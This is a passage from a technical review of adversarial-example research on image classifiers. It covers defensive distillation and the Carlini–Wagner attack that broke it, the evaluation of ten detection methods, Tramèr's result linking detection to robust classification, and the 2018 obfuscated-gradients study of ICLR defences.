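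Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if changing 112 features did not produce the target label. That limit is 14% of the pixels in an MNIST image and 3.6% of the features in a CIFAR-10 image, where each colour value of a pixel counts as a separate feature.

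| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The MNIST rate at T = 100 amounts to four successful attacks in 900 attempts. The defence had little effect on accuracy on unmodified inputs. At T = 20, accuracy went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

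### The re-implementation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reimplemented the defence in a different software library. They kept the original nine-layer design but used a slightly lower learning rate. Their undefended MNIST network reached 99.4% accuracy and their distilled network 99.1%, close to the original figures. In a longer paper soon afterwards, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they also covered CIFAR-10 and again found that JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose. They describe this fall only in words, but it confirms the main 2015 observation.

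The longer paper describes its training settings as identical to the original ones, but for MNIST it lists a momentum (the share of each weight update that carries over to the next) of 0.9, where the original lists 0.5. The original also gives two values for how fast the learning rate decayed on CIFAR-10, 0.5 in a table and 0.95 in the text. Neither discrepancy had any visible effect on accuracy.

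### Why the gradients vanished

Suppose a network trained at T = 100 has two classes, A and B, and correctly labels an image as A. Let g be the gap between the two logits, Z_A − Z_B, and suppose the scaled gap g / T is 5. During training, the network gives B a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067.

The logit gap itself is 500. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of B becomes about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records a probability of zero.

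The gradient then disappears too. With two classes, the usual loss for the correct label is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = −p_B · ∇g

Since p_B is stored as zero, every entry of the gradient is zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. JSMA has the same problem if it uses the gradients of the probabilities, which also contain the factor p_B.

Dividing g by 100 does not move the decision boundary, because the label still changes where g = 0. As with the hard-maximum defence, all the adversarial examples remain.

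Carlini and Wagner's measurements support this account. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

The original paper contained signs of the same effect. Papernot and colleagues reported that the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with eight images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother model, but they had used 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small. They also reported an average confidence of 81.06% at T = 20, counting each wrong answer as zero. Since the network's accuracy was 81.39%, its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged about 99.6%.

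### Restoring the attack

Carlini and Wagner first repaired JSMA. They divided the logits by T, which would turn the gap of 500 in the example back into 5, and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also scored pixels by subtracting the effect on the other classes from the effect on the target, instead of multiplying the two as the original had. With this score, they could choose pixels one at a time without losing accuracy.

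At T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. Still, the results give no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

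Larger logits do not fully explain why distillation stops FGSM. If a distilled network were just an ordinary one with its logits multiplied by 100, dividing them by 100 should make FGSM work as usual. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still stops FGSM after this correction, and that they cannot explain why.

They also don't fully explain why JSMA fails on distilled networks even when it uses the logits directly, which avoids vanishing gradients. They point out that this version gives too much weight to changes in very unlikely classes, and argue that larger logits make the problem worse. But multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change how the attack ranks pixels. Distillation probably changed the networks in some other way that hinders weak attacks.

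### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The longer paper replaced these repairs with a new attack, now usually called the C&W attack. Its main version looks for the smallest L2 change d that makes the network return a chosen label t, by minimising

‖d‖₂² + c · f(x + d)

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the network is from returning t:

f(x′) = max( M(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

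Here M is the largest logit of any class other than t, and κ (kappa) is normally 0. Suppose t is the second of three classes and the logits are (12, 9, 4), so f is 12 − 9 = 3. If a change to the image turns the logits into (10, 10.5, 4), t has the largest logit and f is 0. From that point only the first term matters, so the search works on shrinking the change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the advantage over the loss used in L-BFGS, which keeps rewarding extra confidence after the label has changed.

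Using logits also avoids the vanishing gradient. With a logit gap of 500, f is 500 and its gradient is ∇g, which is not multiplied by a tiny probability.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. In tests with random targets and the pixel method they finally adopted, three versions based directly on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. The logit version always succeeded, and so did the standard cross-entropy loss, but cross-entropy produced about a quarter more distortion. Two of the printed formulas contain errors that matter to anyone repeating the comparison. The cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign, and another takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, but neither error affects the logit version.

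The constant c balances the two terms, as λ did in the L-BFGS attack, but it multiplies the other term. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, the attack always succeeded, but the distortion grew as c increased.

The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. If c = 1 succeeds and c = 0.1 fails, it tries a value between them and keeps halving the interval. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, when they compared losses. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distortion within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

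No single value of c works well for some of the probability-based losses, even without distillation. The gradient of one such loss averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end.

**Valid pixels.** Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Cutting off values outside this range can disrupt the optimiser or leave it at a point where the gradient is zero. The C&W attack instead describes each pixel by a new variable w, which can take any value:

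x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can adjust w freely. For example, a w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of −1 gives 0.12 and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The optimiser also starts from several random points near the original image, to reduce the risk of settling on a poor solution.

Carlini and Wagner rounded each pixel of the finished images to one of 256 brightness levels before counting successes. If rounding made an example fail, they adjusted one pixel at a time until it worked again.

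The L0 version of the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly. After each run it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and it stops when it can no longer change the label using the remaining pixels. The L-infinity version penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a limit, and lowers the limit by 10% whenever all the changes fit within it. Penalising the largest change directly had worked badly, because the optimiser reduced the change to one pixel while the change to another grew.

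### Results on distilled networks

The attack succeeded on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images under all three norms against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average distortion for randomly chosen targets, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
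| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value", with the L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse and the L-infinity attack about the same. That is fair for MNIST but understates the difference on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distortion rose by 82% and the L-infinity distortion by 77%. The changes to the images were still small, since an L2 distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by less than three brightness levels out of 256. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be ordinary variation between networks.

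One other CIFAR-10 value may be a misprint. For the easiest target, the L-infinity distortion falls from 0.0092 to 0.002 with distillation, while every other distortion in the comparison rises.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The correlation between temperature and the average distortion their L2 attack needed was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not make the networks more robust.

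A second method built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferred them to the distilled one, so it needed no gradients from the distilled network. Raising κ forces the target class to lead by a wider margin on the first network, which makes the example more likely to transfer. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, nearly every example transferred at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, this took κ = 40, so distillation again made the attack somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

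*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler and earlier targeted attacks also get past defensive distillation, so breaking the defence may not have required a new attack. The arithmetic above makes this plausible. In the two-class example, the gradient of the loss for the wrong label B contains the factor p_A instead of p_B, and p_A is almost exactly 1. The gradient is lost only if the software rounds p_B to zero before taking its logarithm.

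Such details may also explain why accounts of DeepFool differ. Carlini and Wagner list it among the attacks that fail on distilled networks, while *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) says DeepFool can fool them. The 2022 paper also describes the C&W attack as a common benchmark for new defences.

### The response of the defence's designers

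Papernot and McDaniel published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* in July 2016, the same month as the first break. They showed that FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. This extended the original result to a second attack, but they did not discuss Carlini and Wagner's repaired JSMA.

Papernot and colleagues, who designed the defence, had also found a way around it. They tried their black-box attack on distilled networks, using an undistilled substitute. The resulting images fooled the networks at all three temperatures they tried (5, 10 and 100), although FGSM failed when they ran it directly on those networks. They suggested that distillation had reduced the gradients near the training images while the substitute still had useful ones, and classed the defence as gradient masking.

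Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a replacement. The new method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious images. The first network labels each training image 20 times, with randomly chosen units switched off each time. The more the image's logits vary across these runs, the more probability its new label gives to the outlier class. With their setting, an image with half the maximum variation gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The second network trains on these labels. An adversarial example counts as a success only if this network classifies it as a wrong digit.

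They tested this version only on MNIST. Its accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It recovered or detected a large share of adversarial examples from JSMA and a variant of FGSM when the L2 change was below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some confidence settings. Attacks crafted on substitute networks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests less gradient masking than before.

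Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary. Their results are upper bounds from three kinds of attack on one easy dataset, and do not establish that the new version is robust. The printed training formula is also hard to use, probably because a sign is missing. Its penalty is meant to keep the correct class ahead, but with the stated settings it is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40.

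### Which of the original claims hold

Two findings still hold: distillation lowers the success rate of JSMA as measured, and it only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still lists the defence as robust to the probability-based version of JSMA, and also lists the attacks that break it.

The claim of greater robustness does not hold. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation raised the average share of features an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 13.79%, an increase of 790%. But the JSMA attack stopped at a limit of 112 of 784 pixels, or 14.3%. The 13.79% average is so close to that limit that it probably reflects failed searches more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

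Their explanation is doubtful too. They credited the extra information in the soft labels, but distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. This does not rule out their explanation, because soft labels carry little extra information at that temperature, but vanishing gradients explain the same pattern.

Papernot and his co-authors had warned that L-BFGS, FGSM and other attacks might still work. But they also wrote that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were close to optimal whatever the model, and that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge. To break it the first time, Carlini and Wagner mainly needed to know the temperature and divide the logits by it.

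## Ten methods for detecting adversarial examples

By early 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups turned to detecting these examples and refusing to label them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. The designers of seven of the ten had not released their code, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner reimplemented those methods.

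### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers, who differ in how much they know about the defense. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone. For this case, they used their C&W attack, which had broken defensive distillation. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and tries to fool them together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender built and trained the detector but has neither its weights nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a similar model on other data and relies on adversarial examples transferring from it to the defender's model.

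Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. In the table, "false alarms" are clean images that the detector flags, and "change" is the average L2 norm of the perturbation.

| Method and designers | C&W examples, zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
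|---|---|---|
| Extra output class (Grosse) | MNIST: 98.5% detected | Always succeeds |
| Separate detector network (Gong) | MNIST: 98% detected | Always succeeds |
| Network reading inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, 28% false alarms | Succeeds, with 34% more change |
| Principal components of the image (Hendrycks) | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier limited to leading components (Bhagoji) | – | Needs less change than for an ordinary convolutional network |
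| Principal components of inner layers (Li) | MNIST: 62% detected, 37% false alarms; CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | – |
| Statistical test on batches (Grosse) | Not detected on either dataset | – |
| Density of inner features (Feinman) | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: succeeds, with 86% more change |
| Random dropout (Feinman) | MNIST: 75% detected; CIFAR-10: 95% | 98% success; MNIST: 80% more change |
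| Blurring (Li) | MNIST: 80% no longer misclassified | Succeeds with no more change |

### A second classifier as detector

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples for it, and then trained a new network to put all of those examples in an additional class. On MNIST, the new network detected 99.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.28 and 83.8% of those from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean digits. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones, reporting over 99% accuracy.

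The original results held at first. The re-implementations of both methods detected nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Grosse and colleagues had reported only 83.8% for JSMA, probably because they ran the attack directly on the network with the extra class. When they made the JSMA examples on a substitute network without that class, they detected 97%. Carlini and Wagner then trained both detectors on C&W examples, and on MNIST the detectors caught 98% or more of new ones.

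On CIFAR-10, a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false alarm rate. If 10 images in 1,000 were adversarial, a detector with those rates would flag 7 of them along with 396 clean images. Carlini and Wagner write that neither group had claimed robustness on this dataset. That is true of Grosse and colleagues, whose other tests used Android malware and medical data. But the current version of Gong and colleagues' paper reports 99% to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against FGSM-type attacks. Either they added this result later or Carlini and Wagner overlooked it.

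Both original papers contained signs that the detectors had learned to recognize traces of particular attacks. Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM examples with ε = 0.03. It caught 99.97% of new examples at the same ε but only 0.3% at ε = 0.01, so an attacker could evade it by changing the image less. When trained only on FGSM examples, the MNIST network of Grosse and colleagues detected 9.6% of JSMA examples.

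The existing C&W attack could evade the extra class because it already searches for an image whose target class has the largest logit, and the eleventh class adds one more logit that the target's must exceed. The attack always succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

For the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one function. Let Z₁ to Z₁₀ be the classifier's logits, and let D be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. They defined an eleventh logit:

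G₁₁ = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀)

Suppose the two largest logits are 10 and 7, and D is 0.5. Then G₁₁ is 15, the largest output, so the combined network labels the image "adversarial". If the attack changes the two logits to 8 and 9 and lowers D to −0.2, G₁₁ falls to 7.2 and the network assigns the image to the second class instead of flagging it. (The formula works only if the largest logit is positive.) The C&W attack on this function again succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31. Gong and colleagues had concluded that their detector was hard to evade after it still flagged every adversarial image in their own second round of attacks.

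A limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each with an extra class, on separate halves of the MNIST training data, then transferred examples between them. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, the success rate was also 98%, with an average change of 5.1.

Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but their best version for C&W examples caught only the 81% shown in the table. They found the detector very difficult to train and sensitive to its settings, so Metzen and colleagues might have achieved a higher rate. A higher rate wouldn't make the method secure, because the perfect-knowledge attack evaded the detector with an average change of only 0.227, compared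 with 0.169 when there was no detector.

### Principal components and the blank border of MNIST

Principal component analysis describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much the training images vary along each one, so the last patterns account for almost none of the variation. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on these last patterns. They divided each coefficient by its normal spread, a step called whitening, and used the variance of the last coefficients as a detection score.

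They measured performance as the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On MNIST, the result was 100% for both FGSM and an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 100% for FGSM and 92.8% for the iterative attack.

Carlini and Wagner found the same difference on MNIST with their own attack, then looked for its cause. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always blank, because the digit sits in the middle of a larger grid. The last principal components consist mostly of these edge pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An attack that adjusts every pixel leaves faint grey marks on the border, which no real MNIST digit has.

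Whitening greatly exaggerates these marks. If a coefficient normally varied by 0.0001, a change of 0.1 would become 1,000 after whitening. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed their MNIST score from the 700th coefficient onwards, which includes all 74 nearly constant ones. They reported that every FGSM image scored more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for clean images. A gap that large suggests an oddity in the dataset more than a general property of adversarial examples.

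Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame. Their result contradicts the original conclusion but not necessarily the original measurements, because the two used a different attack and do not report repeating the FGSM test on that dataset.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the score within its normal range. The search then found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner instead allowed changes only to the leading components. The score depends on the last components, so it stayed the same, and the attack still found adversarial examples.

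Bhagoji and colleagues trained a classifier that could use only the leading principal components of an image. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 MNIST models of this kind. The best used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much change to the image as fooling the same type of network with all 784. But that baseline was weak, and even the best model was easier to fool than almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network. It was also less accurate.

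Li and colleagues applied the same analysis to a network's inner layers and passed each image through a chain of detectors, any of which could reject it. On ImageNet, their first detector caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested the method with C&W examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it performed far worse, but they did not check the ImageNet result. False alarms accumulate along a chain. If five detectors each rejected 37% of clean images independently, together they would reject 90%. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the full chain rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

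### Tests on batches and on inner features

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images. They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ, to estimate whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. On MNIST, 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples were enough for the test to detect a difference in all 200 trials.

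A batch of 100 C&W examples passed as clean on MNIST, as did a batch of 10,000, the entire test set, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner do not report repeating the test on FGSM or JSMA examples, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the original batch sizes. Their result doesn't refute the argument about distributions, because a large enough sample might still reveal a difference. But it means the test is of little use to a defender who has to judge images as they arrive. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote accepting that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

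Feinman and colleagues' detector compares an image's features in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if few are close by. Carlini and Wagner print the detector's density formula without the minus sign it needs, so anyone who copied it would give the highest scores to the images farthest from the training images.

The density-based method detected C&W examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density score than the clean images they came from. To evade the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density was above the median for training images. This raised the average change to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing.

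### Blurring and randomisation

Li and colleagues also suggested blurring each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the original paper's claim that this removes FGSM examples. But because the blur is a fixed calculation, they could treat it as the network's first layer and attack both together. This required no more change to the image than attacking the network alone.

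The method that held up best was another proposal by Feinman and colleagues. It relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. The designers expected a clean image to get the same label whichever units are off, and an adversarial example to get varying ones. The detector runs the image through the network many times and calculates the variance of the output probabilities:

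U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

If two runs both return (1, 0), U is 1 − 1 = 0. If one returns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average output is (0.5, 0.5) and U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With 30 runs per image and a threshold of 0.02, the method detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack on this detector largely failed. They combined U with the classifier's logits in the same way as for Gong's detector, but this detector still caught 60% of the examples. U depends on probabilities, whose gradients vary too much in size for the C&W attack to balance its two terms. A designer who tried only this attack could have reported that the detector was robust.

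Their second attempt ignored U. They fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, treated each as a separate network, and searched for one image that all of these networks would classify as the target label. If they all give the same label, the variance is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

With dropout, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the CIFAR-10 figure as five times larger, but it is 6.5 times the 0.169 they give elsewhere for the undefended network. People still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner nonetheless called dropout the only method of the ten that was "not completely broken", because it made a perfect-knowledge attack about as hard as a transfer attack.

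### Why MNIST misled

The extra class, the separate network, the test on the image's principal components and the density test all succeeded on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. The blank border of MNIST images explains only one of these failures. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density test amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbours, an approach that already worked on MNIST without a neural network.

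The size of the perturbations probably matters too. If pixel values in both datasets span a range of 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's earlier work, an L2 change of 2.05 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image averages about 19 of the 256 brightness levels. A change of 0.169 over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image averages less than one level. Detectors therefore have a much smaller change to find on CIFAR-10, whose photographs also have far more natural variation to hide it.

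Defences do not always look stronger on MNIST than on other datasets. Dropout detected more C&W examples on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the added difficulty of evading it was also greater on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner advised testing on several datasets and reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

### From detection to classification

The ten results did not show whether detection was inherently hard or these methods were weak. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. He calls a detector robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it.

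Given such a detector, he builds a classifier that can handle changes of up to ε/2. It receives a possibly altered image x′ and works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image first, that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x. The detector is robust to distance ε, so any such image it accepts must be labelled correctly.

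The classifier therefore has at least the same robust accuracy at half the budget. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. This proof requires a point halfway between two images, which exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms but not under every measure of distance.

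The classifier is impractical because its second step searches a space with thousands of dimensions for an image that a neural network will accept. No known method can do this reliably in a reasonable time, so a strong detector would not provide a usable robust classifier.

Tramèr argues that it would still be a surprising discovery, because researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation at test time. The evidence suggests that the main limit is the amount of training data, and his construction uses the trained detector as it is, with no extra data. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that extra computation cannot help, so the theorem does not disprove any particular detector claim.

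### What published detectors implicitly claimed

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added them up:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors)

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues raised false alarms on 20% of clean CIFAR-10 inputs, missed 19% of attacks and had an ordinary classification error of 5%. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Each detector's implied accuracy was then compared with that of the best classifier available at half the perturbation budget.

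| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse (extra class) | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

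In 12 of the 14 cases, the detector's results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed to have found one. Raghuram and colleagues also reported detection on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one genuine digit with another.

These comparisons depend on how one reads the original claims. Most designers tested their detectors against only a few fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats the results as estimates of how the detectors would perform against the worst possible attack. A claim only to detect FGSM examples would not imply a breakthrough. However, Grosse and colleagues argued that an arms race was "not inevitable", and Gong and colleagues called their detector robust to a second attack.

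A claim can also pass this check and still be wrong. The detector by Roth and colleagues compares a network's logits before and after adding random noise to the image. Its implied accuracy was below that of the best classifier, so it passed, but *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had already reported a way to bypass this kind of statistical detection. That paper proposed replacing the fixed thresholds with a small network trained on the clean and noisy logits, which is again a second classifier.

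Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%. Tramèr considers this weaker support than it looks, because unlimited computation clearly helps to certify a classifier.

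### A detector on real data in 2026

*Shapes are not enough* (2026) used an adversarial example detector to test whether classifiers trained on simulated particle collisions do worse on real ones because real collisions act like adversarial examples. The researchers trained a network to separate clean simulated collisions from adversarial ones, then ran it on real collisions that the CMS experiment had recorded in 2012.

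The detector recognised around 80% of real events as clean even at strict thresholds, so the researchers concluded that this effect probably cannot explain the whole loss of performance. It still flagged some unaltered real events. The experiment measures false alarms on a new kind of data rather than resistance to an attacker, so it gives no reason to revise the 2017 findings.

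## Nine defences from one conference in 2018, and a correction to the paper that tested them

By late 2017, designers commonly tested new defences against strong attacks such as PGD and C&W, and several defences appeared to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from a single conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. A 2020 correction showed that Carlini had rebuilt one of the seven wrongly and that the 2018 attack failed on the correct version, which a different attack then broke.

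### How the nine were chosen

In slides for a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues count thirteen defence papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They tested the nine that claimed to resist a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Because they tested every eligible paper, nobody could accuse them of picking weak targets. An early version of the study covered only eight defences and gave the result as seven of eight.

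Four of the nine defences had complete public code at the time. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it. Xie and colleagues randomly resized each image. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed altering images in other ways before classifying them. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a measure for telling adversarial images from clean ones.

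The other five defences had no complete public code, so Athalye and colleagues had to write at least part of it themselves. The five were thermometer encoding (Buckman), stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon), PixelDefend (Song), Defense-GAN (Samangouei) and cascade adversarial training (Na). For PixelDefend, they also replaced the core image model with a newer one because a trained copy was available. According to the slides, they reproduced the original claims under the original attacks before trying stronger ones.

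### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and required a particular wrong label, chosen at random. The L-infinity budgets below are on a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.031 is about 8 of an image file's 256 brightness levels. A dash means they cite no comparable claim.

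| Defence | Dataset | Norm and ε | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | ImageNet | L2, 1% of the image's own length | over 60% | 0% |
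| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | – | 0%; corrected in 2020 to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | MNIST | L2, about 4 | over 95%, with no limit on ε | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.015 | 16% | Not reduced |
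| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | – | 47% |

Both defences that withstood the attacks rely on adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues is the stronger. Na and colleagues had already tested theirs with a strong attack and claimed little robustness. With perturbations of up to 0.015, their network was 16% accurate under attack, compared with over 70% for the Mądry network.

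For Guo's defence, the study gives the root-mean-square change per pixel as 0.05 in the text but 0.007 in a summary table. The text also describes the allowed change as 1% of the image's length, which would be about 0.005 if a typical ImageNet pixel has a root-mean-square value of about 0.5. The 0.05 therefore probably has a misplaced decimal point.

For Ma's measure, the summary gives 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, but an appendix gives 2% at 0.015. An image that fails within the smaller budget also fails within the larger one, so the best attack at 0.031 cannot leave accuracy above 2% on the same model and images. For Defense-GAN, the 0% accuracy in the early summary table comes from an attack on an idealised version of the defence. The study's MNIST distances are in an unusual unit, the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, so its 0.0051 corresponds to an ordinary L2 norm of about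 4.

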